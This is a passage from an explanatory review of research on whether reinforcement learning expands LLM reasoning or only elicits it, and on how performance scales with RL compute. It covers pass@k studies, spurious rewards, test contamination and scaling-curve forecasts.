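Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Results were similar for programming and for problems with images, although those comparisons started from models that had already had some fine-tuning.

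They also followed one model, Qwen2.5-7B, as it trained on 2,000 competition problems:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems (%) | Pass@256, training problems (%) | Pass@1, other problems (%) | Pass@256, other problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Single-attempt accuracy rose throughout training, while the range of problems the model could solve shrank slightly. After step 150, the model gained 16 points on its training problems but only 3 on other problems, so by then it was largely fitting the training set.

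On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. The trained model solved fewer partly because its attempts were more alike. When Yue and colleagues made its choice of tokens as random as the base model's, it recovered only a little of the loss.

They then asked how likely the base model would be to write the trained model's solutions. They measured this with perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model, like the solutions the base model itself tends to write. They took this as a sign that the training had introduced no new reasoning.

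This evidence is weaker than it looks, because it covers two AIME problems and because an average over many tokens can hide a low probability on a single decisive one. If the base model gives a one-in-a-million probability to an insight in a 1,000-token solution, the perplexity is only about 1.4% higher than if the model were certain to have that insight.

A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested. The pass@k test can therefore detect when a model gains a wider range of abilities, and it detected no such gain in the models trained by reinforcement learning.

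Even if the elicitation hypothesis is right, these models still had a lot of room to improve. Qwen2.5-7B solved 69% of the problems outside the training set when it had 256 attempts at each. Yue and colleagues trained it separately with six reinforcement learning algorithms, and the resulting models solved between 24% and 28% of the problems on the first attempt. Closing that gap of more than 40 points would be a large improvement and would not require any new abilities.

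The training runs were also short, and the model made only 8 attempts at each problem during training. Raising this to 32 improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would change the outcome.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The base models may have guessed some of their correct answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted an attempt as a success only if both its chain of thought and its answer were correct. The study compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with DAPO, using a smaller reasoning model to judge each chain several times.

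The base model caught up with the trained model when only the final answers had to be correct, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning had to be correct too, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Its advantage was less clear on MATH-500, where the base model needed only a few attempts to solve most problems correctly, and it had no advantage on Minerva.

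This reply is limited by its judge, a model with 8 billion parameters that makes mistakes, although Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand. Guessing also cannot explain the results for programming, because a program almost never passes a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues had read the base model's solutions to the AIME problems that it seldom got right. Leaving out one unclear case, five of the six problems had at least one valid solution, but that is too few problems to settle the matter.

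Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the chance that flawed reasoning does. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts are sound, α is 0.9 and β is 0.1. The average reward is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.44. Under GRPO, a sound attempt gets an average advantage of (0.9 − 0.26)/0.44 = +1.5, and a flawed one gets (0.1 − 0.26)/0.44 = −0.4. As long as α is greater than β, training makes sound reasoning more common.

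The effect can be slow. In the paper's training run, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly after 180 steps, but a substantial share of those answers still came from flawed reasoning. The argument also fits the elicitation hypothesis, because it assumes that the model already makes some sound attempts.

### Longer training and combined skills

Short training runs may end before a model discovers anything new. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reported that longer training widened the range of problems its model could solve, according to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The gains were largest where the starting model had solved few problems. According to Wen and colleagues, *ProRL* found new patterns of reasoning after training but also acknowledged losses on pass@k. It attributed the earlier negative results to training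 runs that covered a single subject and stopped too soon.

A model might also gain new abilities by combining old ones. A model that can perform operations f and g separately may still be unable to apply f to the result of g. Yuan, Chen and colleagues report in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2026) that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine basic skills it already has in this way.

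*Select and Improve* (2026) found a less favourable result with chains of small algebra problems, in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts brought large improvements if the fine-tuning examples had included some two-part chains. Without those examples, it brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the separate parts. The paper acknowledges the conflict with Yuan and colleagues and concludes that the model needs some examples of combined problems to start from.

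*Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of ordinary problems so that the answer to one became an input to the other, then tested the trained models on chains of three problems. A model with 4 billion parameters scored 69% on these chains after training on the pairs, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on the separate problems only. A model with 30 billion parameters scored 78% and 58%, respectively.

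In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. They represented each solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, the model solved puzzles with more numbers than it had trained on and produced tree shapes it had not seen before. It learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and remained unreliable on some of the lopsided shapes.

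Models do worse when training covers only separate skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on each of two mathematical skills after training, yet in almost all cases they failed on problems that needed both. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that called for a different kind of strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on single skills may not be enough for combined tasks, while training on combined tasks also improves the single skills.

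Reinforcement learning can therefore help a model that sometimes combines skills successfully to do so in longer and less familiar cases. There is much less evidence that it can teach a model a kind of strategy the model never used before training.

### Gains and losses in the same model

Cheng and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, trained two models by GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems. One was Qwen3-14B-Base. The other was Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model that had already learned to follow instructions. Training lasted 200 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 attempts at each, or about 1.6 million attempts in all. They then drew 1,024 attempts at every test problem, before and after training:

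| Test | Qwen, pass@1 (%) | Qwen, pass@1,024 (%) | Gemma, pass@1 (%) | Gemma, pass@1,024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 73.0 → 87.1 | 97.8 → 96.6 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 94.8 → 94.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 | 24.4 → 27.8 | 80.0 → 76.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 | 18.1 → 20.5 | 66.7 → 60.0 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7 → 25.8 | 63.1 → 63.7 | 23.3 → 21.2 | 55.7 → 54.9 |
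| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 | 9.1 → 7.3 | 16.0 → 30.0 |

In mathematics, pass@1,024 fell in five of the six comparisons, in line with the findings of Yue and colleagues. On BoxNet, a puzzle about moving coloured boxes to their targets, pass@1,024 rose sharply for both models, although neither had trained on such puzzles.

The changes on AIME involve too few problems to be strong evidence. After training, Qwen no longer solved two problems from the 2024 exam, which it had solved in 3 and 1 of its 1,024 attempts before training. It newly solved two problems from the 2025 exam, in 24 and 1 attempts. Cheng and colleagues calculate that changes of this size could easily arise by chance, with a p-value of 0.5 for each exam. Even when a model fails a problem in all 1,024 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 0.29%, the upper limit at 95% confidence.

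Some of the other changes are too large to be chance. On one BoxNet puzzle, Gemma failed in all 1,024 attempts before training, which suggests a success rate below about 0.3%, and succeeded in 749 (73%) afterwards. It had to deliver three boxes and move one of them to a neighbouring square first. In one pair of attempts that Cheng and colleagues compare, the original model delivered one box and the trained model delivered all three.

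Training also made the model lose some abilities. Cheng and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen on the mathematics problems plus 5,000 programming problems. One CodeContests task asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, in at least one case by sorting the list first. The trained copy never solved it, because every program it wrote was too slow. Across CodeContests, the trained copy failed on 22 problems that the base model had solved and solved 12 that the base model had not. Its single-attempt score still rose from 19.7% to 31.6%, mostly because it became more reliable on problems that the base model could already solve.

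Gemma showed the opposite pattern on BoxNet, where it solved more puzzles after training but succeeded less often. It lost 2,819 correct attempts on the 16 puzzles it could solve both before and after training, and gained 1,011 on 14 puzzles it could solve only afterward. Either pass@1 or pass@1,024 can therefore rise while the other falls, so a change in one doesn't reliably predict a change in the other.

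### New routes to an answer

Training could change how a model solves problems without changing which ones it can solve, and pass@k would not detect this. Cheng and colleagues compared the methods, or routes, that Qwen used before and after the mathematics training. They took 240 questions from six benchmarks and drew 16 responses per question from each version. A language model described the strategy in each response and then grouped the descriptions, with no indication of which version had written which response. Responses that differed only in notation or arithmetic counted as the same route. Simplifying an equation and searching through every possible case, for example, counted as different routes.

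After training, the average number of routes per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 (95% interval for the decrease: 0.38 to 0.78). But 487 of the trained model's 3,840 responses, or 12.7%, took a route found in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question.

A route's absence from 16 base-model responses does not prove that the route is new. If the base model uses a route 5% of the time, a sample of 16 responses has a 44% chance of missing it. If it uses the route 1% of the time, the chance is 85%. The true frequency of a route absent from all 16 responses could still be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence. A second batch of 16 responses from the base model would also contain some routes missing from the first, and only a comparison of the two batches could show how much of the 12.7% comes from training.

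One programming problem was to find the places where one pattern of text occurs close to another. All 16 of the base model's responses compared the positions pair by pair, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used binary search, which repeatedly halves a sorted list. A shift of that size is unlikely to be chance. But the base model could already use binary search, and did so in half of its responses to a different problem, so training had changed when the model used the method.

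Cheng and colleagues describe such shifts with a mathematical model in which a language model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Suppose it picks strategy A in 1% of attempts, B in 9% and C in 90%, and training favours A and B. In the idealised limit, C disappears, while A and B keep their ratio and rise to 10% and 90%. The success rate then grows tenfold on a new problem that only A can solve and drops to zero on one that only C can solve. Pass@1,024 is most sensitive to problems with success rates near 1 in 1,024, so small shifts among rare strategies can raise or lower it.

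This shows that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies could produce both the gains and the losses. It doesn't rule out new strategies, because the mathematical model assumes a fixed list. Cheng and colleagues also use the mathematical model to explain how scores grow with training compute.

### Random rewards and leaked test problems

Some of the evidence on both sides comes from tests that may measure something other than reasoning. *Spurious Rewards*, first posted in June 2025, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by rewarding its answers at random. The model's MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the training rewarded correct answers.

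On average, random rewards should push each token's probability up as often as down. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to the limits that GRPO places on each change. Suppose a token had a probability of 85% when the model wrote the attempt, and the limits are 20% of that value above and below it. Downward pushes stop below 68%, but upward pushes would stop only above 102%, which no probability can reach. The limits can therefore block only downward pushes, so the token tends to become more likely. For a token at 50%, the limits are 40% and 60%, and the two effects roughly balance. As a result, random rewards strengthen what the model already tended to write, such as the code-like reasoning that Qwen's mathematics models often use.

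Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue instead that Qwen had seen the test. They gave models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The rates for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark published after Qwen2.5, Qwen completed none of the problems. If a model has memorised the answers, even uninformative training may make it recall them. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) studies what changes inside the model when this happens.

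To rule out memorisation, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems of 5 or 10 steps and used a reward graded by how close the answer came. Only correct rewards brought steady improvement. Random rewards brought little or none, and rewarding wrong answers made the model collapse. With correct rewards, Qwen's average score beat the untrained model's best of 16 attempts, but Llama's did not. This is only modest evidence that training can take a model beyond what its base model can do, because the untrained model might do as well if given more than 16 attempts.

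Faulty starting scores also exaggerate some of the gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the scores of Qwen's mathematics models depend heavily on the prompt's layout. Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent improvement on MATH-500 only brought the model up to what it had already scored without the standard chat layout. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar criticism of several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the score its base model gets with a good prompt, which requires no training.

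The cause of the random-reward gains is still in dispute. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this work, reports that the gains largely vanish on the 2025 AIME, which fits the memorisation account. But it also cites a study that found gains in models other than Qwen and judged the effect of GRPO's limits too small to explain them. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used correct and random rewards to train versions of the open model OLMo 2 saved at different points in its training. The earliest versions barely improved with either, later ones improved with correct rewards, and some from the middle stage of training reached high accuracy even with random ones. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so those gains must have come from what the model had already learned.

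A higher MATH-500 score from a Qwen model is poor evidence that reinforcement learning taught it anything. Leaked problems can also favour the base model in the pass@k test, because hundreds of attempts give it many chances to recall a solution it has seen. Many of the comparisons by Yue and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models on tests that Wu and colleagues found to be contaminated.

### When a one-in-a-million success becomes reliable

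Taken strictly, the elicitation hypothesis is almost impossible to refute. A language model gives nearly every sequence of tokens some probability, so the base model can already produce nearly every solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even tokens picked at random would eventually spell out a correct proof. Their argument is based on base models succeeding within 128 to 1,024 attempts, which is few enough for anyone to run.

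The distinction between new and existing abilities is therefore one of degree. If a base model solves a problem once in a million attempts, it has about a 0.1% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024. Training that raises the success rate to 90% only makes the model do more often what it could already do, but for users the ability is new. The test settings make the distinction even harder to draw. Both Yue and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues excluded the least likely tokens when they tested the models, but Cheng and colleagues allowed every token during training. The model could therefore find solutions during training that would never appear in the test of the base model.

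A model can fail at a task almost every time even when every step is familiar to it. If a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half of the time, it completes the whole task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its reliability to 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time.

Reinforcement learning could hardly start with that task, because only about one in 60,000 groups of 16 attempts would contain a success. But the same model completes a task of five such steps 3% of the time, so a group of 16 attempts has a 40% chance of containing a success. If practice on short tasks raises reliability to 90% per step, the model completes 12% of the 20-step tasks, which is enough to begin training on them. The results on combined skills suggest that this kind of progression works, at least when the model has some examples to start from.

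If so, the base model's pass@k on the hard task is a poor predictor of how well the model can do after training. Performance can rise well above that score as long as developers can supply tasks of intermediate difficulty. Progress would stop at problems that need a step the model almost never takes and that no easier task teaches. The near-zero scores in *OMEGA* suggest that such problems exist.

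Open mathematical problems could offer a cleaner test, because a model cannot have memorised a solution that nobody had found. A correct proof would show that the whole system can go beyond its training text, but not that reinforcement learning supplied the ability. The proof might combine familiar techniques in a new order, and the base model might have found it with enough attempts. To find out, a developer would have to run the base model on the same problem with the same tools and amount of computing power. Proofs written in a formal language would suit this comparison well, because a program can check each one and reject lucky guesses.

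## How performance grows with reinforcement learning compute

The argument for steep progress depends on a model's score continuing to rise as its developer uses more computing power for reinforcement learning. This RL compute includes the power needed to generate the model's attempts at problems. Researchers mostly use one of two formulas to relate the score to RL compute. Either the score levels off at a ceiling, or it rises by the same number of points with every tenfold increase in compute, without limit. A fitted ceiling applies only to the model, training method and set of problems it was fitted to, and developers change all three.

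### The two formulas

The saturating curve is

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the score after training with compute C. R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling, which the score approaches but never passes. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the gain from R₀ to A. B sets how sharply the score climbs around that point. Changing C_mid or B changes how much compute the model needs to get close to the ceiling, but not the ceiling itself.

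The log-linear formula, already used for o1's two curves, can be written as

R(C) = R₀ + b · log₁₀(C / C_ref)

C_ref is a reference amount of compute the researcher can choose freely, and b is again the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. R₀ is now the score at C_ref, where the logarithm is zero.

If R₀ is 0.2, A is 0.6, B is 1 and C_mid is 1,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one processor running for one hour), the saturating curve gives 0.2 + 0.4/2 = 0.40 after 1,000 GPU-hours, 0.2 + 0.4/1.1 = 0.56 after 10,000, and 0.60 after 100,000. The straight line that touches this curve at 1,000 GPU-hours has a slope of b = (A − R₀) · B · ln(10)/4, or 0.23 for every tenfold increase in compute.

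| GPU-hours | Saturating curve | Log-linear formula |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| 300 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3,000 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 0.60 | 0.86 |

Between 300 and 3,000 hours, the two formulas differ by only about 0.01, which is less than the noise in many tests, but at 100,000 hours they differ by 0.26. Beyond about 400,000 hours, the straight line predicts scores above 100%, which are impossible.

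Early progress is also fast under both formulas. In the invented case, the first 1,000 hours raise the score by 20 points, the second 1,000 by about 7 and the third by about 3. So rapid gains soon after a method appears don't show which formula the method's later progress will follow.

### Forecasting a long run from its first half

The best evidence for the saturating curve comes from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). The experiments, done largely at Meta, took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most of them trained a model with 8 billion parameters on several passes through about 53,000 mathematics problems. The researchers kept 1,000 of the problems out of training. Every 100 steps, they had the model attempt each of these 16 times and scored it by the share of correct attempts.

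The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the saturating curve to scores from the first 50,000 hours, leaving out the first 1,500, when scores rise quickly and don't yet follow the curve. The fit gave a ceiling of 0.645, and scores in the second half of the run stayed close to the curve. They repeated the test with Llama 4 Scout, a larger model from Meta, and a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours matched the scores up to 45,000.

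This result is useful, but a factor of two or three is a short distance on a logarithmic scale. The fitted value of B for the longest run was 1.70. At that value, doubling the compute near the ceiling closes about 70% of the remaining gap, so little is left to forecast once a run has begun to level off. In pretraining, developers forecast large runs from much smaller ones, whereas this method can help a developer decide whether to continue a run only after a good part of it is complete.

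The forecast also depends on the choice of formula. Khatri and colleagues tried a power law common in pretraining, R(C) = A − D/C^B, where D is a constant. When they fitted it to the same scores, it gave a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean the model eventually solves every problem. When they left out the first 5,000 hours, the ceiling fell to 0.74. The saturating curve gave 0.645 both times. The power law gave the right ceiling only when they fitted it to scores from late in the run, between 30,000 and 60,000 hours.

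They also repeated one training run three times to measure how much the ceiling varies by chance. It varied by at most 0.015, so they treat differences of less than 0.02 between methods as noise.

### Methods with different ceilings

Khatri and colleagues combined existing techniques into a training method called ScaleRL and compared it with four published methods, including GRPO and DAPO. ScaleRL had the highest fitted ceiling, at 0.61. The 100,000-hour run reached 0.645, but it used larger batches. Methods that did better with little compute sometimes ended up lower, so the method that does best in a short comparison may not be the best for a long run.

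One of the largest differences came from rounding errors. In their setup, some processors generate the attempts and others update the model, using different software that calculates slightly different probabilities for the same token. GRPO and its relatives adjust the model according to the ratio of two such probabilities, so small errors can distort the training. Calculating the model's last layer with more precise, 32-bit numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Someone looking only at the original curve could not have known that the lower ceiling came from a numerical fault rather than a limit on what the model could learn.

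The gain from an improvement like this depends on what else is in the recipe. Khatri and colleagues undid ScaleRL's design choices one at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Most versions reached nearly the same ceiling and differed mainly in how quickly they approached it. Undoing the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but hurt the larger Scout model. The other parts of ScaleRL had apparently made the smaller model less sensitive to the errors.

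Increasing the maximum length of an attempt from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 slowed training at first but raised the performance ceiling, and so did using larger batches. Dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time also raised the ceiling. Varying the number of attempts per problem between 8 and 32, with the total batch size kept the same, had almost no effect.

### Larger and better base models

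Performance also depends on the base model. Scout uses 17 billion parameters for each token, about twice as many as the smaller model in the ScaleRL experiments. Scout had a much higher performance ceiling and surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to a model with a trillion parameters, 63 billion of them active for each token. The researchers, mainly from Renmin University of China and the Chinese company Ant Group, started from a base model and trained it without worked solutions, as DeepSeek had done with R1-Zero. They trained a smaller model, with 104 billion parameters and 7.4 billion active, the same way. After the first stage of reinforcement learning, the larger model scored 84.2% on the 2026 AIME and the smaller one 65.3%.

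Tang and colleagues conclude that a larger model has a higher performance ceiling and trains more efficiently. But they fitted no curve, so they judged the ceiling from where the runs ended. The larger model also needs about 8.5 times as much compute per token as the smaller one. Their claim that the larger model's advantage widens on harder tests is only partly supported. It led by 16 to 22 points on all six tests given to both models, and its lead was smallest on the February 2026 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, where both models scored lowest.

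A study of the Qwen2.5 family covers more sizes. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained 63 models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. They described the share of test problems that a model fails, L, by

log L = −k(N) · log C + E(N)

N is the number of parameters, E(N) sets the starting level, and k(N) measures how quickly the model improves. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the failure rate by 10^(−k). If k were 0.1, a model that fails 60% of the problems would fail 48% with ten times the compute and 38% with a hundred times.

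Larger models had a higher k, but the advantage levelled off. Tan and colleagues fitted this with

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

where K_max is the highest possible rate and N₀ is the size at which a model learns at half that rate. The fit to models of up to 32 billion parameters correctly predicted how fast the 72-billion-parameter model would learn. Beyond 32 billion, extra size brought little further gain in k. With a small budget, the 32-billion-parameter model even did better than the largest one, because the same compute paid for more training steps.

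The same formula fitted Meta's Llama 3 models. But after the same kind of training, the 70-billion-parameter Llama reached about 50% on the test problems, compared with about 59% for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen. Qwen's mathematics-heavy pretraining probably accounts for much of the gap.

In Tan and colleagues' formula, the failure rate keeps shrinking towards zero, so scores have no ceiling below 100%. Their models may still have had one. Most of their data come from the period when scores were rising fast, and Khatri and colleagues found that a power law fitted to the earlier part of a run missed the ceiling.

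They also tested whether reusing a fixed set of problems soon limits a model's improvement. They kept the total amount of training the same but used fewer problems and repeated them more often. Repeating each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, but 100 repetitions led to overfitting. A developer can therefore raise RL compute for some time before needing new problems.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess to separate the effect of pretraining from that of model size. Chess models are small enough to train many times, and a program can check every move. They pretrained models on records of human games, fine-tuned them on sequences of possible moves as a kind of chain of thought, and then trained them by reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. They tested 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning.

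The models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between pretraining loss and score was −0.93 at low RL compute and −0.99 at high RL compute. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster, with a larger b in the log-linear formula. Shen and colleagues used that formula because most of their runs ended before the scores levelled off. Only the runs with their 20-million-parameter model were long enough for them to fit a ceiling, which was higher when the pretraining loss was lower.

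They found the same pattern in a language model with a billion parameters, which they trained on mathematics starting from 14 points in its pretraining, between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. The best share of the total budget for reinforcement learning rose as the budget grew, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. Their models are tiny by current standards, so the exact numbers may not hold for larger ones. But the results suggest that reinforcement learning won't replace pretraining as a source of progress, since better pretraining makes each unit of reinforcement learning compute improve performance more.

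### What happens when a developer changes the training

The invented model with a ceiling of 0.6 scores 0.56 after 10,000 GPU-hours, and ten times as much compute would add only about 0.03. A method that raised the ceiling to 0.7 would add 0.09 with no extra compute, so a sensible developer would look for one instead of continuing the old run. The developer's results over time would then consist of pieces of many curves, each with its own ceiling.

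After 2,800 steps of training the trillion-parameter model, Tang and colleagues switched to harder problems, and its scores kept rising. By the end of the first stage, its chains of thought had become very long and training was becoming unstable. The researchers collected the model's shortest correct solutions, had it cut out the redundant parts, and fine-tuned the original base model on the result. This alone raised the AIME 2026 score from 84.2% to 88.1%. They then resumed reinforcement learning without the drift penalty and with a different way of averaging over tokens, and the score reached 92.5%. The share of wrong answers had fallen by more than half since the end of the first stage, so a ceiling fitted to that stage would have predicted the final score poorly.

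Developers may not be able to keep making such changes. They can correct a numerical error only once, and a larger base model needs more pretraining and more compute for every attempt. In a third stage, Tang and colleagues trained their model to work with short, medium and long limits on answer length, and its AIME score fell to 91.4% even with the long limit. None of the fitted formulas predicts how quickly developers will find improvements.

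### How far the forecasts hold

Cheng and colleagues compared the two formulas on the two copies of Qwen they had trained, one on mathematics alone and one on mathematics and programming problems. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

Over the first 200 steps, the formulas were almost indistinguishable, and both explained more than 99% of the variation in the scores on average. After that, the model trained on mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear formula. The scores of the model with the extra programming problems levelled off, and the log-linear formula increasingly overestimated them. A modest change in the training problems apparently changed which formula worked better.

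In mathematics, the forecasts held well up to about twice the compute used to fit them. They were much less reliable for programming and planning, and results on individual tests were noisier than the average across tests. Khatri and colleagues had mostly tested their forecasts on problems from the same collection as the training problems. That is easier than forecasting how a model will do on other work, which is what developers usually want to know.

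Cheng and colleagues' mathematical account of how training changes which strategies a model chooses also explains why both formulas fit. They show that either formula can match the resulting scores to within 1% while the chance of choosing a working strategy rises by up to 30 percentage points. The proof makes strong simplifying assumptions, including a single training problem, but it shows that a close fit over a limited range is weak evidence about what happens outside that range.

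The same caution applies to *Introducing Muse Spark*, Meta's April 2026 announcement of a new reasoning model. Its plots show pass@1 and pass@16 growing log-linearly on the training problems. Accuracy on problems outside the training set also rose smoothly. In Shen and colleagues' larger chess models, by contrast, pass@16 hardly changed during reinforcement learning.

Meta measured compute in training steps, but a step takes more compute when the model's attempts are longer. Meta also penalised long thinking, and on some tests the model's answers grew longer, then shorter, then longer again. A line that is straight when plotted against steps might therefore bend if plotted against FLOP. The announcement's text gives no figures for the slope or the compute used, so outsiders can't estimate how much further the trend might continue.

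### When the test causes the flattening

A score measured in percent has to level off, even if the model keeps improving. Suppose a model's accuracy rises from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%. Each step removes nine tenths of the remaining errors, but the first adds 9 points and the second only 0.9. On the 2026 AIME, the best models that Tang and colleagues list score about 98%, so scores on that exam can rise by only about 2 more points, however much the models improve.

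The choice of performance measure can matter a lot for forecasts. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks, not language models, to play the video games Starpilot and Craftax. The usual measure, average points per game, was a poor basis for forecasts because a program can improve for a long time without earning many more points.

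The Google DeepMind researchers therefore used Elo ratings, the system known from chess. Starpilot and Craftax are single-player games, so the researchers had every program play the same levels and, for each pair of programs, counted a win for the one that earned more points on a level. Each tenfold increase in compute raised the ratings by about 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. If the ratings follow the standard Elo scale, a lead of 241 points means winning about 80% of the time. The fitted line gave good forecasts for up to 100 times the compute, a much longer range than in any of the language model studies.

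Elo has no maximum, so it avoids the flattening that percentages cause. But it only compares programs with one another, so a steady gain in rating could correspond to shrinking gains in anything useful. Even with this measure, Zheng and colleagues found that the best network size in Craftax didn't always grow with compute. They connect this to a known problem in which the skills a program has already learned dominate its experience and delay the learning of others. They argue against expecting scaling laws in every environment.

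The maximum score of 100% can't explain every plateau. The long ScaleRL run levelled off with about 65% of attempts succeeding. Some of the test problems may have had wrong reference answers, and others were probably too hard for the model. A plateau at that level suggests a real limit for that combination of model, method and problems, while one at 98% may only show that the test has become too easy.

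### Ord's estimate for a large jump

Ord uses the log-linear pattern to argue that reinforcement learning scales badly. He read the slope from o1's training curve, and a chart from OpenAI's launch of o3 broadly supports that slope over a wider range. The chart covers three tenfold increases in RL compute for o1 and a fourth for o3. Across all four, the score rises from about 26% to 88%, or 15 to 16 percentage points per tenfold increase.

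Ord then estimates how much more reinforcement learning compute it would take to match the jump from one GPT generation to the next, which took about 100 times as much pretraining compute. Two earlier studies, one of them on board games, suggest that matching a hundredfold increase in training compute takes about 1,000 times the inference compute. Ord's own comparison suggests that reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference does for the same gain. A factor of 1,000 is three tenfold increases, so reinforcement learning would need six, or 1,000,000 times the compute, which he calls "breathtakingly inefficient".

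The calculation is sensitive to its inputs. If reinforcement learning needed only 1.5 times as many tenfold increases in compute as inference, the estimate would fall from 1,000,000 to about 32,000. If 100 times the inference compute were enough to match a GPT generation, the estimate would fall to 10,000 with Ord's original ratio. Ord presents the figure as an educated guess, and the slopes behind it come mainly from one mathematics exam.

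The estimate also assumes that developers will get the same return from each tenfold increase as they did between o1 and o3. That return could fall if scores approach a ceiling, as they did in the ScaleRL experiments, or rise if developers also improve the base model, the training method or the training problems. The o3 chart may already include some of these improvements, because it combines the training of two different models and OpenAI hasn't published what else changed between them. If so, the 15 points per tenfold increase would overstate the effect of extra RL compute alone, although they might still describe developers' progress in practice.

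## The argument for steep progress, and how much room there was to scale

A method that needs ten times the compute for each equal gain can still improve quickly, as long as its developer can afford the next few increases. Under log-linear growth, the pace of improvement is

points per year = b × (tenfold increases in compute per year)

where b is again the gain from each tenfold increase. Ord's estimate concerns b, which he considers small. The argument for steep progress concerns how fast compute can grow. Developers have been raising the total training compute of their largest models about fourfold a year, which is 0.6 tenfold increases, since log₁₀ 4 is 0.6. A training stage that starts out very cheap can grow much faster than that for a while.

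### The premises

The best-known version comes from Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay he published in January 2025, shortly after R1 came out. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, made a longer case for general readers the next month. Put together, their argument has four premises:

1. Each tenfold increase in RL compute brings a steady gain.
2. Developers at first spent far less on reinforcement learning than on pretraining.
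3. They could therefore multiply that spending by ten several times in quick succession.
4. Enough suitable training problems exist, and the gains reach work that people value.

If all four hold, progress is steep until spending on reinforcement learning catches up with the rest of the training budget.

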